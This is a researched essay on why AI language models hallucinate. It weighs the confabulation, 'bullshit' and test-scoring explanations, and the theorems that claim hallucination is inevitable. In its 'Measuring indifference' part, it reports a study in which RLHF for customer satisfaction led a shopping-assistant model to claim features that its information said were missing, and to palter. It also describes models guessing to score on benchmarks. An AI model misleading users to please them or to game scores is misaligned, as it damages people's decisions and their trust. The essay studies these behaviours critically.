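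An invented citation often consists of typical parts. It may give a paper that doesn't exist an author who works in the field, a journal that publishes such work and a title like many others.

Questions can also provoke confabulation in both people and models. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. De Boer and colleagues note that both people and chatbots may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar wrote prompts to provoke such errors in a small Llama model and judged 59% of its 608 answers to be confabulations. Because the prompts were meant to cause errors, that rate doesn't measure how often the model confabulates in ordinary use.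 Confabulations were more common when the model had no earlier conversation to draw on, particularly if the question contained a false premise or asked for something the model didn't know.

It is less clear what goes wrong in the patients' brains. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides have severe amnesia but don't confabulate, while patients who confabulate still have at least part of it. This fits the earlier finding that people with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine a coherent scene. A person seems to need a working ability to construct memories in order to construct false ones. But damage to any of more than 20 brain areas can lead to confabulation. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* sets out two competing explanations, that patients misplace real memories in time or that they search a deficient memory and retrieve the wrong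 thing. The first can't apply to a network with no personal past. The second is a closer fit, but for now "confabulation" works better as a description of what a network's errors look like than as an explanation of them.

Some computer scientists have given "confabulation" a narrower meaning that they can test. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as giving answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer "KRASG12C" on one attempt and wrongly answer "KRASG12D" on the next. The definition excludes cases where a model repeats a common misconception from its training data or "lies" to earn a reward, so many hallucinations don't count as confabulations.

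### John Dean's testimony

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers the word "confabulation". "They shouldn't be called hallucinations, they should be called confabulations," he said on the programme StarTalk in February 2026 (transcribed by The Singju Post). He argues that people don't remember by retrieving stored records either. Events change the strengths of connections in the brain, and a person later uses those connections to build a plausible account. Some details will be right and others wrong, and the person may be equally confident of both. Hinton thinks chatbots do the same, and that confabulating makes them more like people.

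His example is John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel. In June 1973 Dean told the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary about dozens of meetings, in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". He didn't know that Nixon had been recording conversations in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with transcripts of the recordings.

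The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury had indicted seven men but no senior officials. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that the chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, had kept him informed, and praised his work. Dean also recalled warning that the affair might unravel one day. The transcript of the opening contains none of this. Later in the meeting, Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon eventually complimented him for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean didn't remember that.

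Dean's recall was much better for the first hour of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, when he delivered a prepared report. He remembered Nixon's repeated assurances that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars, but placed them in a meeting eight days earlier. Neisser called such memories "repisodic", meaning that what seems to be one episode stands for a series of repeated ones. Dean was often wrong about who said what and when, but he was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it.

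In his retelling, Hinton mistakenly said that Dean placed people in meetings they hadn't attended, but Neisser reports no such case.

The example shows that a person who seems to be trying to tell the truth can give detailed, confident and false testimony. But Dean may not have been typical. Neisser guessed that reconstruction played an exaggerated part in Dean's testimony because Dean was ambitious and inclined to put himself at the centre of events. Dean also had some sense of the limits of his memory. When Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had said that no one in the White House had been indicted, Dean said he couldn't recall. He claimed to remember something close to Nixon's exact words only after more questions, and he was wrong.

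Dean's testimony was useful because the committee mainly needed to know about the cover-up, which had come up repeatedly. But someone who asks a chatbot for a reference needs one particular paper, so a typical one that doesn't exist is no use.

### Does a similar error have a similar cause?

Hinton had made the comparison in an earlier talk, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. Marcus mainly argues that many mechanisms can produce the same error. A man who gives the wrong date for a meeting may have forgotten it, misread his diary or lied, and each would need a different remedy.

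Marcus also thinks the errors differ from human ones. ChatGPT once claimed that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects it confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He wrote that he had never met a person who made up something so outlandish, except as a joke. The clinical cases weaken this argument, because MG's friend was as fully invented as the chicken, and both are plausible to a stranger. Marcus could fairly answer that healthy people rarely invent such things, whereas chatbots do so without any damage.

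In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus adds that a model produces true and false statements by the same process of statistical reconstruction and never checks them. Using the same process for both doesn't much distinguish models from people, since on Hinton's account human memory also reconstructs true and false details alike. The lack of checking was a better contrast when Marcus wrote than it is now, because recent models can do some checking, as GPT-5.5 Pro did when it reviewed its own disproofs of the Erdős conjecture.

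Still, Marcus is right that the likeness doesn't establish a common cause, and even researchers who find the comparison useful agree. De Boer and colleagues say that people and models behave similarly when they fill gaps and keep a story coherent. But they describe the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different, since a language model has no memory of events it has lived through.

### Bullshit, soft and hard

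Frankfurt published his essay "On Bullshit" in 1986. A liar has to keep track of what he believes is true in order to say something else. A student bluffing through an exam on a book she hasn't read doesn't have to do this. She wants to sound as if she has read it, and some of her answers may happen to be right. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter necessarily misrepresents "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

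In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to ChatGPT. They thought his condition about misrepresentation was too strict for some of his own examples. In one, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She was almost certainly not trying to deceive him about her knowledge of dogs. So they distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

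Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes like this:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth.
3. If it does, its intentions reflect its design, which is to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. True sentences are often likely ones, so it will be right more often than chance, but truth is a by-product.
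4. Either way, it is indifferent to truth.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish ChatGPT from a rock, which also has no intention of telling the truth, because ChatGPT produces sentences that look like statements of fact. They are more tentative about whether it produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT is trained to produce text that could pass for a person's side of an ordinary conversation. If that function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to seem like someone with beliefs to report. They acknowledge that this depends on contested views about the mind.

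This argument, like Karpathy's view of hallucination, applies to true answers as well as false ones, so it can't explain why one citation is real and another isn't.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the concept of bullshit doesn't apply to something that isn't an agent. This objection to step 2 seems right. A printed railway timetable has no intentions and appears to state facts, but we don't call it bullshit, because the people who compiled it tried to get the times right. The argument then has to rest on step 3 and on what developers train their models to do.

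Step 3 describes pretraining well, but post-training can reward a model for being correct or for admitting that it doesn't know. Some current models decline most of the AA-Omniscience questions they can't answer correctly, which a bluffing student wouldn't do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could say that such a model merely imitates a careful speaker. But if its claims reliably depend on how likely they are to be true, the remaining disagreement is about whether it really cares about truth, which matters much less to the person using it.

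### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure that dependence. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability *p* that a model gives to a statement being true, which they treat as its belief, with what it claims, *y*, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *σ*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

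Here *m*₁ is the model's average belief for statements it asserts, *m*₀ is its average belief for statements it denies, and *σ* is the standard deviation of its beliefs. The share of statements it asserts is *q*, and the correlation between belief and claim is *r*.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that consistently lies, denying the first two and asserting the others, also gets 0.01, because lying requires attention to the truth. A model that sincerely reports mistaken beliefs gets the same low score, and only the sign of *r* distinguishes it from the lying model.

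They used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training that rewards responses people rate highly. In their main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, lacked it, or left the matter open. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature changed as follows:

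| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training left the model's knowledge of the products largely intact but made it less committed to reporting that knowledge.

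This is a problem for both views. If indifference to truth came from the basic design of language models, the assistant's claims should have been unrelated to its information from the start, but before RLHF they matched it fairly well. Confabulation could describe the middle row, where the assistant filled a gap, but not the bottom row, where it had access to the correct answer and usually gave the opposite one.

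The index depends on an estimate of the model's belief, which the researchers get by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its reply. If that estimate is noisy, the correlation falls and the model looks more indifferent than it is. The models were also small and old by current standards, and a developer who rewarded accuracy might get the opposite result. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF raised the frequency of each of four kinds of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. A language model graded those responses, and human raters barely agreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

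One of the four kinds is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After RLHF, it harmed customers' choices in the shopping experiment more than the other three kinds did. Because every sentence may be true, paltering isn't hallucination, and a test that checks facts one by one would miss it.

### What each name suggests about remedies

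If models confabulate, their output mainly needs to be checked. Smith and colleagues recommend human oversight in medicine and compare it to the right half of the brain restraining the left. De Boer and colleagues draw on therapy for people who hear voices, in which patients learn to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether others share it. A developer could similarly have a model review its own reasoning, compare its answer with another model's, or tie the answer to sources.

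The confabulation view would be hard to defend if models had a reliable internal signal that they were inventing something and stated it as fact anyway, because a patient who knew that the friend didn't exist wouldn't be confabulating. Researchers have directly tested whether models do this. Errors that stay the same no matter how often the question is repeated would also count against the narrower definition, and asking again wouldn't expose them.

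Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that a model connected to a database would use it to make its text more convincing, not to convey the information in it. They noted that ChatGPT still made regular mistakes in mathematics when connected to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha. Large and dependable gains in accuracy from such connections would be evidence against their view. It would also count against their view if a model kept to its own estimate of the truth when a false answer would please the user more.

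The shopping experiment suggests changing the reward instead. For example, customers could rate the assistant after using the product, when they would know whether it had the feature. But this remedy doesn't depend on calling the output bullshit. The training rewarded answers that pleased customers, and because false claims about the product often did, the model learned to make more of them.

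## The case that it is ordinary error that scoring rewards

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) think that a pressure like the one on the shopping assistant makes hallucination persist in general. They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements for the same statistical reasons that any program misclassifies some of its inputs. Later training doesn't remove these errors because developers judge models by tests on which a guess can gain points but never lose them. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI.

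Kalai and colleagues compare a model that hallucinates to a student who bluffs in an exam, but they blame the exam's scoring rather than the student. Their account explains hallucination without appealing to imagination, damaged memory or indifference to truth.

### Generating true statements and recognising them

Researchers have long studied why programs that sort things into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues connect those mistakes to the ones a language model makes when it writes. They imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which half the statements are valid and the other half are plausible errors. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above a certain threshold and rejects it otherwise. A model that wrote only valid statements, in the proportions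 of its training text, would do well. If a model does badly, some of its output must be wrong:

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and the source of its training text produce statements above the threshold.

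Suppose a model has to state the birthday of a woman whose birthday was not in its training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about which is right, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date on the test, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_test is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's answers will be wrong, or 99.7%. The true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

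The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test, and valid statements make up the other half. The errors are equally likely to appear, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which means it writes the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test. Suppose the model also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

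The inequality holds for any model, but it is useful only if |V|/|E| and δ are both small. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model produced statements above the threshold too rarely, raising all their probabilities together would make the training text more likely, which is the goal of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. A small δ means that the model's output resembles its training source in one respect, whereas calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

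A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. But its δ would be close to 1, because that answer is rare in its training text, and the formula wouldn't guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues also assume the training text has no errors, so they expect real error rates to be higher. The proof doesn't depend on how the network is built or whether it writes one token at a time. An unlucky early token can add errors, but a model would make some without it.

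### Facts that appear only once

Pretrained models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that come up constantly. Some facts follow no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which was published in 1977. No rule determines that year, so a model can learn it only by reading it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets, where a program can learn to tell cats from dogs but no program could learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture.

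To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 800 are about a few celebrities, each mentioned many times, and 200 are about people mentioned only once. The Good–Turing method uses the share of statements about people mentioned only once, here 200/1,000, or 20%, to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. The collection could easily have left these people out, so their number suggests how many others are missing.

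A model that imitates this source well will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays were not in its training text. It has to guess those dates, and 364 guesses in 365 will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors can all be about people missing from the training text, because the model could memorise the birthdays of the 200 people mentioned once.

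The exact theorem is a little weaker. With *s* for the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and *N* for the number of examples, it says that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If *s* is 20%, |E| is 364 and δ is 0, a billion examples guarantee an error rate of about 19%, and a million guarantee only about 8%. A thousand guarantee nothing. On the other hand, Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be hardly more than *s*, so with enough data the estimate is nearly exact.

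The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training gives the model no information about a birthday it hasn't seen. The true date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so no training method could prepare the model for it.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for it. A model that imitates its source will say "I don't know" as often as the source does. That reflects what the writers didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model doesn't know.

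*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, tested the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination. It used a controlled setting with statements about films, such as who starred in or directed *Dune: Part Two*. According to Kalai and colleagues, this follow-up work largely supports the link.

The theory has an advantage over the views that treat all output as dreaming or bullshit, because it predicts which statements will be false. A pretrained model should be reliable about Einstein's birthday and unreliable about a date that appeared in one obituary. But the theory is worse at explaining invented citations, the most notorious hallucination. Researchers advertise their papers, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers' references. Few titles should be singletons, so the bound gives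 no reason to expect many false titles.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute invented citations to a different cause, which they call a poor model. A neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database would be, even if both were built from the same text. The clearest example of a poor model in their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is letter counting. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. For citations, however, the term "poor model" doesn't explain why the network stores titles badly or why it then states them confidently.

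### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training can correct many of these errors, and Kalai and colleagues agree that many techniques have reduced hallucination. They argue that developers have a reason not to use them fully, because most tests reward accuracy alone. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point, while a wrong date and "I don't know" both score zero. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess will have a higher expected score than abstaining.

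Two OpenAI models show the effect. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues ran both models on it:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard that ranked the two models by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction was not due to less knowledge.

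"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests, including SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

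This survey shows what the tests reward, but not how strongly developers respond to those rewards. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect is indirect, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, and each choice can favour a model that guesses. That is plausible, but measuring how much hallucination it causes would require developing similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

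### A penalty that makes guessing costly

Examiners solved a version of this problem long ago. Some examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest a penalty that depends on how confident a model ought to be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect a guess to be worth

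*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*.

Suppose *t* is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model is 60% sure of a date. A guess would gain 1 point with probability 0.6 and lose 3 with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. If it were 80% sure, a guess would have an expected score of 0.2, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy scoring.

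Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive. With *t* at 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. A guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, again less than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they found it easier to explain in a prompt.

Penalties for wrong answers were not new to AI either. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself (an "open rubric"), and to do so in the main tests that developers already compete on, including SWE-bench, instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests that few leaderboards include. The warning in AA-Omniscience's instructions comes close to an open rubric, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty.

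Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. If a test hides its penalty, a model's score depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to suit the number the examiners picked. A good model that knows the penalty can guess when wrong answers lose no points and decline to answer when they lose many.

### Testing open rubrics

To see whether open rubrics would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucination in four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results with and without this check, and its last column gives the net score (correct minus wrong).

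| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told that errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy on ordinary questions, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have left it out. It raised every score when the rubric was open.

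The gains in the middle column come partly from a change in the method. When the researchers told a model to guess, the check made it choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which would probably improve accuracy under any rubric. The check also improves scores under a penalty that the model hasn't been told about. On ordinary questions, it raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28 and Grok 4's from 2 to 21. Announcing the penalty without using the check raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

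The models did much worse with large penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. On a different test, AA-Omniscience, a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, got 79 answers right and 12 wrong per hundred questions. Those answers would score 43 points with a penalty of 3 and −29 with a penalty of 9. Nobody told the model about either penalty, and it might have abstained more if they had.

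### Objections to the proposal, and signs of adoption

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering. A model might learn to adjust to a stated penalty and still treat a question about a drug dose with no more caution than one about a pop song. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use in this respect. If examiners could agree on the right scores, such tests could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be without being told. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than getting an elevator's weight limit wrong.

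Sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained is also crude. A model that isn't sure of a birthday might say "sometime in autumn", which is more useful than "I don't know" and less likely to be wrong than "30 September". The preprint counts any reply with at least one falsehood as an error, even a long biography with forty true statements and one false one, though it acknowledges that counting degrees of error would be natural. A developer could satisfy that rule by making the model write short, vague biographies.

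Another objection is that tests are only one source of the pressure to guess. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. If a company trains its model on users' ratings, or loses customers to a rival that always answers, a better leaderboard won't remove the reason to guess. The assistant in the shopping experiment learned to mislead customers without any leaderboard.

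There are some signs that developers have begun to count errors against their models. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after the preprint, also uses one. Kalai and colleagues consider a net score better than plain accuracy, but it makes guessing worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure, and that threshold is far too low for some purposes. Adopting a net score for factual questions is also a smaller step than rewriting the main programming and mathematics tests.

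### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have proved theorems that appear to show that no language model can stop hallucinating. OpenAI responds that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Its preprint gives the example of a program with a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is. The program answers those questions and well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Any proof that hallucination is inevitable must either exclude this program or define hallucination differently.

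#### The calibration theorem

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the earlier version of the result about facts seen once. They imagine a model that writes without a prompt, after training on *n* independent documents that each contain at most one fact and no errors. The facts are arbitrary ones, like the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They also assume that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

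hallucination rate ≥ *m* − miscalibration − 300 × |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√*n*

where *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe something mentioned nowhere else, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false.

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. It applies to models whose output matches the statistics of their source. A model that says "I don't know" instead of inventing what someone ate for lunch no longer matches those statistics, so its miscalibration is large and the lower bound on hallucination disappears. The reply that models can abstain therefore fully answers this result, and post-training can move a model in that direction.

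The word "calibrated" can make Kalai and Vempala's theorem sound worse than it is. A model that abstained on exactly the facts it didn't know would be badly calibrated in their sense, because its training text is full of statements about things like what someone had for lunch and has few admissions of ignorance. But its confidence could still match how often it was right. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that is truthful and also reports its confidence accurately.

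#### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion from fewer assumptions. It defines a language model as any computer program that always finishes and returns an output, and the truth as a function *f* that gives one correct output for each input. A model counts as hallucinating if, however much it is trained, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one input.

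Their proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some collection, and list all possible questions. Then define the truth so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

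| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| The truth | no | yes | yes |

Each model's answer in bold is wrong. The same method works for an infinite list of models, which can include each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. If the answers can be any text, one can also choose each truth to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

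The proof defines the truth based on the models' answers. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of truths that the model gets wrong, but the truths of our world need not be that set. In one of these invented worlds, the chemical symbol for gold is not Au, so the program with the database is wrong about it there, though it is right in our world. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, but this shows only that real questions include some hard computations, not that the facts people ask about are arranged so that a particular model gets them wrong.

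Even infinitely many errors may not matter much. A model that failed on every question longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many questions, but nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, if the developer knows something about how long the inputs tend to be. This is compatible with the theorem by Xu and colleagues, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of coming up. Suzuki and He's result doesn't show how to get enough data about facts that somebody wrote down only once.

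Under this definition, even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, because it is an output that differs from *f*, although it asserts nothing false. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly counts silence or refusal as failure when a model is asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Such a response may be a failure, but it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also presents the diagonal argument as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

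Xu and colleagues discuss the reply. They accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but say that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". They also exempt models that use outside sources of knowledge, such as search engines and databases. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a chatbot that looks things up and says so when it finds nothing.

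Imamura shows that part of the argument still holds when a program may abstain. A formal theory of arithmetic that is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. Logicians have shown that no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may respond in any way to the rest. A program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory does settle. A program could avoid this by searching for a proof for as long as it takes, but on an undecided statement it would run forever without telling the user that it had no answer.

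A model that can abstain can therefore avoid false answers, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. This limit applies to some mathematics, but not all. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle determine whether each statement is true. The limit also doesn't apply to birthdays or court rulings, which a finite list could hold. Imamura makes no claim about how often real chatbots hallucinate.

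#### The auction of ideas

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model instead. He pictures its components, such as the attention heads that pass information between tokens, as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. He wants the auction to have four properties:

- components report what they know truthfully
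- the credits and charges for their contributions add up to zero, so that the answer claims no more confidence than they supplied
- every component with relevant knowledge gains by taking part, or at least doesn't lose
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows

He uses a theorem from economics about auctions and similar schemes to prove that no method of combining the bids has all four properties when the components compete to assert a fact that they all hold. This proof assumes that the components' knowledge is independent, an assumption he admits is usually too strong for real networks. He proves related results for components that give probabilities and for a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind most language models.

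Karpowicz's example is a question about the outcome of trade talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but none about how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%. It could reply that it has no information about the outcome, which is true but leaves out the information it does have. Or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. He objects that users may find this last answer irritating and unsatisfying. But it is true and uses all the information the model has, and most people who needed to rely on the answer would prefer it to the invented tariff cut.

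Karpowicz says that his theorem doesn't prove that the output must be false. He uses "hallucination" to mean more confidence than the components justify, which a correct answer can also have. In the transformer version, the size of the excess depends on how one divides the network into components, so a different division changes it without changing the model's output. His result concerns how a network combines information, and a model can satisfy it and never state a falsehood if it gives up some completeness. He suggests that a medical system should make that choice, while a writing tool might not. He also thinks "imagination" may be a better name, and that word fits his definition better than it fits a false citation.

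#### What abstaining requires

So none of the three results shows that a model must present false statements as fact. The program with the database avoids errors easily because the questions it can answer are fixed in advance, whereas a chatbot has to work out whether it can answer each new question. OpenAI points out that this can be easier for a model with less knowledge. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with a little has to judge whether it is enough to answer. The four models that scored below zero under the larger penalties were allowed to abstain and given a reason to, but they still answered too often.

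## Whether invention and falsehood share a mechanism

The scoring account explains why a model guesses when it could abstain, but not how the network produces the guess. On the imagination view, a model uses the same ability to invent a physicist for a novel and an author for a nonexistent paper. If so, weakening that ability should make the model state fewer falsehoods.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about whether invention and falsehood share a mechanism. In one, researchers switched off parts of a network that matter for writing stories, and the model then answered more factual questions correctly. In the other, researchers compared 79 models and found that the more imaginative ones made fewer unsupported claims. Both results can be true, but in each study the researchers conclude more than their results support.

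### Variety and error rise together

An earlier study, *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025), tried to measure the link between hallucination and creativity from models' answers. It gave four Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, factual questions that had at least three accepted answers, and sampled 50 replies to each question. The hallucination score was the share of wrong replies. The creativity score was the number of different correct answers among the 50, after a program had grouped answers with nearly the same meaning.

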